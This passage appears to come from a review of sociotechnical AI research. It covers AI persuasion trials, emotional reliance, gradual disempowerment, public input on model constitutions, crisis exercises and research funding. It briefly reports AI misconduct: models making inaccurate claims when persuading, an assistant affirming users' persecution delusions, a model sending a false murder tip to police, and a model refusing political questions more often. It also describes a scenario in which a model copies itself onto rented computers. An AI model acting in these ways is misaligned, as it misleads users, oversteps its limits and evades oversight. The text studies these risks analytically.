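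The most persuasive models made many checkable claims in their conversations. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. Claims were often less accurate when models made more of them. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Falsehood itself did not seem to make models more persuasive, though. A model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told only to provide information. If so, making models more truthful would be worthwhile for its own sake but might not make them much less persuasive.

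### From opinions to actions

A ten-point shift on a scale might not change what anyone does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, in which models asked people to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

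In the second experiment, the strategies that worked best for changing opinions differed from those that worked best for getting signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the worst for getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

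The researchers also found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. They had only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a question about AI and elections should specify whether it concerns changing opinions or getting supporters to act.

### AI against professional persuaders

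People also try to persuade one another, so it is useful to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The best could win £1,000.

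| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

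AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and AI raised it by 21p.

Most of these effects faded. When the team contacted people five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to transform anyone's politics. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, but these experiments did not test that.

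Tests of the models alone could have counted their claims and checked how many were true, but not shown which ones people would believe. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims. Text analysis also could not have predicted that deep canvassing, a method that works for human campaigners, would do worse for AI than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

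### What stays open about persuasion

The experiment differs most from ordinary life in that the researchers paid people to take part. Few voters may want to spend a quarter of an hour discussing tax policy with a campaign's chatbot. A field experiment could offer such a chat to randomly selected voters and measure the average effect across everyone offered it, including those who ignored the offer. That effect would probably be much smaller, but knowing it would be more useful to an election regulator.

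Effects across society are harder to test. If both sides in an election use equally persuasive AI, their efforts might cancel out, or the company that supplies the model might gain influence by deciding what it will argue for. An experiment that pairs each voter with one chatbot cannot show whether either would happen. Researchers could give each person chatbots from opposing campaigns, or compare which positions the main models will and won't argue for.

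### Reliance: one word for several problems

The AI Security Institute uses "overreliance" for cases where many people or companies act on wrong outputs, or are unprepared when an AI system suddenly becomes unavailable. Other researchers worry that people will depend on chatbots emotionally. These problems need different studies, because someone can depend on a chatbot emotionally without following bad advice from it.

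The Institute points out that existing benchmarks for legal and medical advice measure what a model can do, but measures of how people use it are lacking. A researcher could give participants an invented legal problem and a chatbot that answers correctly for some of them and wrongly for others. The share who follow the wrong answer measures overreliance. The share who reject the right answer also matters, because a person who ignores all AI advice would look like a perfect user if the study measured only overreliance. A benchmark score gives neither number, and a more accurate model could make overreliance worse if people stop checking its answers.

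Emotional dependence takes longer to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

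Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so this result doesn't show that heavy use harms people. Lonely people may have talked to it more. Finding out whether chatbots make people lonelier overall would also require a group that did not use one.

A survey would have the same problem. If people who use AI as a friend report more loneliness, AI friendships might be the cause, lonely people might look for AI friends, or something else, such as moving to a new city, might explain both. Surveys are better for finding out how common the behaviour is.

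### Designing a better trial of reliance

Researchers could separate cause from effect by recruiting people who already use a chatbot for company and asking a random half to cut down for a month. They could then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who failed to cut down, because dropping those people would leave mostly those who found it easy, who may have been less dependent to begin with. Asking people to cut down is also easier to justify ethically than asking vulnerable people to use a chatbot more, but some might lose support they need, so researchers would have to watch for that.

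Choosing which outcomes to measure deserves as much thought as designing the study. If a company counts only how long people use a product, it will record emotional dependence as success. Asking participants how lonely they feel is more informative, but they might stop noticing what they have lost. A researcher could also ask how often participants met friends, and repeat the questions after six months.

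Ordinary tests of a model usually assess one reply at a time. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* argues that such tests can detect toxic or biased text but miss subtler harms that build up over many conversations. For example, a sympathetic reply to a lonely teenager would pass any test of its content. Finding out whether the teenager stops calling friends after three months of such replies requires studying the teenager, because the transcript of a single conversation can't show it.

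Even a good trial of individuals leaves out effects on the people around them. If half of a class confides in chatbots, the other half may have fewer friends to talk to. To detect this, researchers would have to randomise whole schools, for instance by giving some a programme to reduce chatbot use, and then measure loneliness among all pupils.

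## Studying questions about power and institutions

Researchers can't run randomised experiments on some of the largest questions in sociotechnical agendas. These include whether people could gradually lose control of their societies, who should decide how AI models behave, and whether governments could cope with an AI emergency. With enough money, researchers can randomise people, workplaces and even schools, but they can't assign half the world's governments to hand decisions to AI and the other half to keep them. Researchers instead study these questions through theory, history, indicators, pilot projects and exercises, and no single result is likely to settle any of them.

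### Losing control without a takeover

In many accounts of AI catastrophe, an AI system seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route, in which no system needs to seek power and each one may do what its owner asked. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
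2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to the rest.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

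An economy produces coffee for ordinary people because they have money to spend, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, wages will stop being the main way people get money. Few companies will insist on close human oversight, because those that do may lose to faster competitors.

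People could become richer even as they lose control of the economy. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. They now have 200 units, twice as much as before, but don't control the other 800. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if, for example, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

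States depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order. Governments that don't need their citizens' taxes can more easily ignore them, as happens in "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income. A government that taxed AI companies and had automated security forces might have little reason to listen to its citizens. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft and interpret laws too complex for voters to follow.

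The argument about culture is evolutionary. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, a harmful idea can survive even if it ruins the people who hold it. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

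One system might fix a problem in another, but this can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but become dependent on a government that no longer relies on them.

### Would people let it happen?

Most of this is theory supported by historical comparisons, which don't all support the same conclusion. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their experience is weak evidence about a state that barely needs its people.

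The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that most people could lose influence, but that it's unlikely everyone would. If AI earns no wages, the income goes to the people who own the machines. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. On this view, the more likely dangers are extreme power for a small elite, or AI systems that don't do what people intend.

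This is a serious problem for the claim that all of humanity would lose power, though people outside the elite still could. Ownership may not protect the elite for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett draws a different conclusion from the same history. He points out that few people now regard the aristocracy's decline as bad, and asks whether a peaceful decline of humanity could also be good from an impartial point of view. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, who also needed food, housing and courts. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the AI systems would do with their power and whether their interests count morally, and we cannot learn either from history.

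In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios contain almost no resistance. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. In practice, people organise, strike, vote and change their minds about a technology, sometimes because they have heard a frightening forecast. Jedlička therefore expects the approach of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict. This conflict would make a smooth loss of human power less likely, but could itself be dangerous.

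According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), people may not notice cultural disempowerment, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. Someone who has come to prefer AI companions, for example, won't feel that anything is missing. People who don't notice a change can't resist it. The claim is plausible but hard to test, since both contentment and complaint could count as evidence for it. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by asking people now which changes they would regret, and repeating the questions years later.

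Another forum essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions how well institutions serve people today. If they already serve people badly, estimates of how much influence people could lose to AI will be wrong, and the proposed remedies may be wrong too. A study of AI in government should therefore record how much influence citizens had before the government adopted it.

The slow pace also affects priorities. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests leaving most of this work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help them. That is a reasonable argument for postponing detailed remedies but not measurement, because researchers can't collect a baseline retroactively.

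### Measuring who is in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as people's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine their future. The word "reset" matters because it includes the ability to change those goals later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes losing influence from permanently losing any realistic means of regaining it. For example, a city that lets AI allocate its housing has given up some control, but it can regain that control if it still has the staff, records and legal power to do the job itself.

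Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each part of society. All of them are easier to collect than to interpret.

| Area | Proposed indicators | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP; share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Owners may still set the aims and be able to overrule the decisions |
| State | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security | Laws were complex before AI |
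| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by AI; number and depth of relationships with AI | People may get more of what they want |

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that AI adoption is not the same as disempowerment. For example, a programmer who has AI write all the code may be able to build far more than before. To test whether people who approve AI decisions are only rubber-stamping them, the post suggests sending them some decisions they ought to reject. In CV screening, an employer could let researchers insert a few excellent CVs with very low AI scores. If recruiters reject them all, they are only rubber-stamping the AI's decisions.

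Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take a more mathematical approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They study decisive coalitions, groups whose members can together settle a decision, and especially minimal ones, which would stop being decisive if any member left. They measure how these coalitions are distributed, how big they are and who belongs to them.

On a five-person hiring panel that decides by majority, any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If AI systems replace two of the people, only one of the ten coalitions is still entirely human. If AI replaces a third person, the remaining two can no longer decide anything by themselves, while the three AI systems can. The majority required is three in every case, so a researcher has to look at its composition.

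Counting votes can still miss much of an AI system's influence. If an AI system draws up the shortlist for a panel of five people, it has no vote but may have rejected 95% of the applicants. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and treat it as a separate way for people to lose influence. They also describe a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a handful of people, so researchers would still need to distinguish rule by AI from rule by an elite. The measure proposed in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, could help because it concerns how much power different groups have to shape AI.

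Moon and Boudreaux recommend checking whether an organisation could restore human decisions if it had to. One practical test could be to switch off the housing system for a week and see whether the staff can cope. Repeated failures would be good evidence for the gradual disempowerment argument, particularly if organisations knew about them and carried on. There would be less reason to worry if organisations regularly took decisions back when AI made them badly.

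### Disempowerment in real conversations

The largest measurement so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. It covers 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The team came from Anthropic and universities, and included two of the researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" calls someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. One of its examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into thinking that economic needs should come first, or write their public comment for them and misstate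 their position.

The researchers could rarely tell from a conversation what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. The researchers saw summaries of groups of similar conversations, which protected users' privacy.

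| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
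| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

In some of the worst cases, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, users sent partners or family members messages the assistant had written, and later told it they regretted doing so. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations.

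These rates are rough. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". False alarms also matter when what is being measured is rare. If the model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The study may also undercount, because it missed everyone who regretted following the assistant's advice but never told it so.

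The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain the trend. But people who leave ratings aren't typical users, and this group may have changed over the year or become more willing to discuss personal problems.

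Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, except when there were signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values. Those signs often included expressions of regret. People whose beliefs had become distorted mostly seemed satisfied. User ratings are therefore a poor safeguard, which gives some support to the concern that people may not notice what they are losing.

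The study is only weak evidence about society as a whole, because it covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. Sharma and colleagues themselves describe the larger scenario as more permanent and structural. They suggest that what they studied could be connected to that scenario, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflects anyone's values. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people and organisations for years.

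### Asking the public to write the rules

Companies already decide a great deal about how people and AI interact, because they write the rules for their models. The theorem about incomplete proxies gives a reason to worry about groups whose interests those rules leave out, but not a method for including them. In one pilot, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public what the rules should be.

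Anthropic trains models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges possible answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write one. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it was not balanced by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. It also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

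Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements. Participants submitted 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. After the organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained.

To choose among these statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. They estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the two shares. The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was about 0.72. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. One with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.38 and is left out, even if the first group is so large that most participants agree with it.

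The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between answers. Then they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour rather than forbidding bad behaviour. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics, and people who compared them found them similarly helpful and harmless.

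The two models answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public's model seemed to refuse political questions more often. This probably explains why its answers matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, even though it followed the public's rules.

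Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow individual principles. In May 2026, Anthropic was still asking how to measure a constitution's influence on a model after release. The pilot also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, where values often matter most.

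### Majorities, minorities and companies

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because it protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to group them. With two groups in a sample of about a thousand, 30 people who share an unusual problem would hardly affect the result. The public's rule about disability shows that a majority may look after a minority anyway, but the minority then depends on the majority's goodwill.

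In a 2024 study called STELA, researchers at Google DeepMind held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States and asked them to react to a language model's answers. Focus groups like these can draw out reasons and experiences that a vote on one sentence would miss. But they are too small to show what a whole population wants, and they don't settle what a company should do when the groups disagree. Focus groups could suggest rules for a larger sample to vote on.

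The organisers also have a lot of power. In the Anthropic pilot, they wrote the first statements, removed some of the participants' statements and chose the cut-off. For example, they dropped the rule that AI should report illegal activity because changing a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. That made sense for a chatbot in 2023, but it would be harder to justify now that a model has sent a false murder tip to the police, and the public might have strong views on when a model should contact the authorities.

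Huang and colleagues published their data and described these choices, so outsiders can check how much each one mattered. But a company can run an excellent consultation and then ignore it. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how models should respond, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI changed the document to address some of the disagreements, but participants had no power to make it address the rest.

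These pilot projects show that a company can collect public views and train a working model on them, but not that the public's rules are better or that people would accept them as legitimate. The evidence would be more convincing if an independent organisation repeated the process with different people and got similar rules, or if a company promised in advance to adopt the result or explain every exception. If small changes in the starting statements or the cut-off produced a very different constitution, it would be hard to call either version the public's.

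### Rehearsing a crisis

No public process can prepare a model for every emergency, so somebody will sometimes have to respond quickly. In a tabletop exercise, small groups talk through a realistic scenario under time pressure and decide what they would do. Borchers (2026) notes in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* that tabletop exercises need much less equipment than technical exercises on a simulated computer network, and also suit managers and others in less technical jobs.

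The American research organisation RAND runs "Day After AGI", a series of role-playing exercises in which participants act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis. Girven counted 52 sessions over about a year, or around six for each of nine scenarios. They took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, which at two hours per session works out to around 13 people in each.

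*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had three main priorities: the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a biological scenario, lists proposals that include tracking the spread of dangerous capabilities and improving early warning of outbreaks. Both lists include ways to understand a threat sooner.

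Scenario exercises often include uncertainty by design. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes one it ran in *Responding to the Unknown*. It gave participants unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. Participants played different government departments and other organisations, and had to share what they knew.

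Such exercises are good at revealing gaps. If two agencies each expect the other to take charge, this may come out within an hour. It helps if the players are the people who would respond to a real incident. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as their country's cabinet. When something goes wrong, these officials may remember the experience and know how to reach each other.

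Crisis exercises can't show how likely a crisis is, because their scenarios are invented. They also provide little evidence of how leaders would behave after three weeks of little sleep, with lives and careers at stake. Participants' recommendations are only opinions. People who have just struggled without a plan will naturally ask for one, but the exercise hasn't tested whether a plan would have helped.

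In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 experts, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). SecurityWeek reported that CISA intended to put the lessons into a playbook and then hold a second exercise to test it. Researchers could also give the playbook to a random half of the groups. Six sessions per scenario would be enough to detect only a very large difference between groups with and without the playbook, so this would require many more groups.

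### Planning for scenarios nobody has rehearsed

Preparing for one scenario can leave a country unready for another. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use this example to argue that governments should ask which abilities would be useful across many scenarios.

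Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, a planner can ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud provider shut the model down.

Mengesha and colleagues collected four kinds of scenarios: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. They made the scenarios within each kind as different as possible. An older American list shows why this matters, since 12 of its 15 national planning scenarios were related to terrorism. The researchers then rated whether a government capability would apply in each scenario, whether it could be ready in time, how well it would work, whether anything could replace it, and what harm it might do.

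Most of the abilities would not be ready in time without preparation. Existing institutions seemed better placed to handle biological and cyber threats than loss of control or concentration of power. Coordinating institutions and cooperating with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the researchers tried. When they counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, coordination fell sharply in the ranking and restricting the deployment of AI systems came first.

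Mengesha and colleagues stress that these results are provisional. They had rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and had done the rating themselves. A larger panel might well change the order. The method is still useful for choosing what to rehearse, because an ability that many scenarios require but nobody has tested is a good subject for the next exercise.

In its May 2026 agenda, Anthropic asks what a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress driven by AI itself, would look like if it really tested company leaders, boards and governments. One answer is to hold the drill without warning and measure what people do. An organiser could plant a harmless fake incident and time how long the company takes to find it, stop it and tell the authorities. The organiser could then compare these times with the real-life delays after the false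 tip in Philadelphia. If companies and agencies did much better in repeated surprise drills and in the next real incident, that would be good evidence that they were becoming better prepared, and much stronger evidence than a successful tabletop exercise.

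## Who pays for the work and who runs it

Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations all pay for sociotechnical research on AI. They differ in how much they can spend, which data they control, and how much an unwelcome result would hurt them. Studies range from a few inexpensive interviews with recruiters to trials that cost millions because they give displaced workers an income for several years. Many studies also need data that only a company or a government holds.

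### The UK's systemic safety grants

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and its staff at first concentrated on how models could be misused or cause harm by accident. The institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* argued for a wider focus, because the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate.

The scheme opened on 15 October 2024. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase would use £4 million of the £8.5 million total to fund around 20 projects, with 12-month seed grants of up to £200,000 each.

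The Institute paid for work on a model's surroundings rather than the model itself. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024) uses misinformation as an example. Projects could look for ways to build trust in legitimate digital content even if AI output is often unreliable, but training a model to make more accurate statements was out of scope. Applicants could make any plausible assumption about AI in the next two to five years, but the Institute was less interested in highly advanced abilities that might take much longer to arrive.

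The sample topics ranged from finance and farming to emergency services. One question was how insurers could price both rare catastrophes and the continuing harms that fall on particular communities. Another was what contingency plans a hospital or power company would need if its AI failed.

More than 300 teams applied. As the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes, over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the Institute made the final choice of 20. So fewer than 7% of applicants got a grant. Universities led 17 of the winning projects. The topics included:

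- how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them
- how automation affects operators' skills
- AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents, and how to prevent public disorder
- the use of AI agents in judicial decisions
- the privacy risks of AI in smart glasses and other wearable devices

A few winning projects were closer to technical safety work, such as one on certifying AI agents that operate computers and another on confidential computing for AI models. Evidently the Institute either found it hard to separate work on models from work on their surroundings, or chose not to separate them strictly.

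The size of the grants also limited which questions researchers could study. A team with £200,000 and a year could interview people, build a prototype or record conditions before a new law took effect, but it could not continue long enough to see what the law did.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute (AISI). techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes a stronger focus on security risks, including threats to the nation. Social research continued despite this shift.

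The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, lists six kinds of risk: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, AI systems that escape control, human influence, and societal resilience. Societal resilience was a new activity for 2025. AISI planned to track how people and organisations use AI, with interviews, case studies and field observations as well as statistics. It prioritised sectors where people may encounter AI without being able to control it or consent to it.

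Research on how AI influences people relies mostly on laboratory studies. It covers open persuasion, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for people to notice. It includes the large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The new name may have affected which social topics AISI studies more than how much social research it does. AISI looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. Its *Navigating the uncharted* names four priorities for the societal resilience team: overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. The labour market, education and justice are on a wider list of subjects to monitor. A study of unfair rejections by a CV-screening model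 would therefore be harder to justify than a study of trading agents.

AISI also funds outside work on these priorities through its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Shortlisted applicants develop their proposals with an AISI researcher, which can improve the proposals but also gives the funder influence over the design. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. A university can manage that more easily than a small charity without savings.

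Technical work has received much more money. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project* reports that an international group of funders gave over £27 million to more than 60 alignment projects in its first round. That is nearly seven times the amount given in the first phase of the systemic grants, and the average project received more than twice the maximum systemic grant. The comparison is imperfect because AISI also employs its own social researchers, and several companies and foundations helped pay for the alignment work.

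### Where the British programme stands in late 2026

The systemic grants look more like a single round than a continuing programme. The government had promised to release the remaining £4.5 million in later phases, but AISI's grants page listed the application window as closed and gave no date for another. AISI does expect to run further academic grant programmes.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed human influence and societal resilience among its main research questions. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced in May, includes research on societal resilience.

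In public, however, the government emphasises other work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) concentrates on cyber defence, tests of new models and preparation for serious incidents involving AI agents. One plan that would suit a systems researcher very well is to find ways to identify and report near misses, as aviation does. Later in October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, mainly to test AI systems, study their risks and develop technical standards.

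A different body, the AI Economics Institute (2026), is now responsible for many questions about work and markets. It is a joint organisation of the Treasury and the science department, and it published its prospectus in June. It plans to study how firms adopt AI, how the gains are shared between workers and owners, and whether AI helps a few firms dominate their markets. It will also commission outside research.

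techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the new money for the AI Economics Institute at £23 million, beside more than £415 million for AI security. Much of the security money will pay for laboratories and cyber defences, so this isn't a direct comparison of research budgets. Even so, a researcher who can present a social question as a security question will probably find more money.

### What happened in the United States

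American agencies retreated further from social questions. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research, began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants for misinformation research. A national advisory committee had urged the US AI Safety Institute to take on broader societal concerns, but that June the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

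Britain was funding research on AI-enabled disinformation at about the time the US National Science Foundation was cancelling such work. A public funder that is independent of AI companies may still change its priorities after an election, which is a serious problem for studies that need five or ten years. A researcher planning such a study would be wise to find a second funder.

### The Anthropic Institute

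Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, a research institute led by co-founder Jack Clark, in March 2026. It combines three existing teams. One tests the limits of what the company's models can do, one studies how people use them, and one studies AI's effects on the economy. Anthropic also hired academics, including the economist Anton Korinek, to study how AI could change economic activity, and Matt Botvinick, to lead work on the rule of law.

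The agenda followed in May. It has four areas, and the questions here are paraphrased.

| Area | Two of the questions |
|---|---|
| Economic diffusion | If AI does the junior work, how will anyone become an expert? Could companies and governments slow AI's spread in particular sectors, as central banks use interest rates to slow inflation? |
| Threats and resilience | Does AI give attackers a lasting advantage in hacking and biology? What would be the equivalent of the Cold War hotline for a crisis involving AI? |
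| AI systems in the wild | What happens to people's beliefs when much of a population consults the same few models? Which tools would let outsiders study real use of AI? |
| AI-driven research and development | How can anyone measure the overall speed of AI research? Should governments or companies have the power to slow it? |

Honest answers to some of these difficult questions could cost Anthropic money. Slowing AI's spread in a sector, for example, would reduce its sales there. But the agenda has no question about copyright in training data, data centres' energy use, or the political influence of AI companies. Political influence would have been a natural subject, since Anthropic enlarged its public policy team when it launched the Institute.

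Anthropic wrote the agenda with staff from across the company and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic expects the Institute's findings to become an important source of information for the Trust. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) reports that the Trust elects a majority of the company's board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Findings unfavorable to the company can therefore reach people who have power over its board and less to gain from its sales.

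That is better than having a research team report only to managers. However, a single share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The Trust also works inside the company, so telling the trustees about a problem doesn't make it public.

### A fund for large experiments

In July 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to research by outsiders on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets five priorities:

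1. **Workplaces.** Employers could introduce AI in different ways at randomly chosen sites, for instance comparing systems designed with workers against systems that managers impose.
2. **Changing jobs.** Researchers could test retraining, apprenticeships, or benefits that follow workers from one employer to the next.
3. **Income support.** Most unemployment insurance assumes that people will soon find work. The fund would pay for trials of longer support, including unconditional incomes that people can live on.
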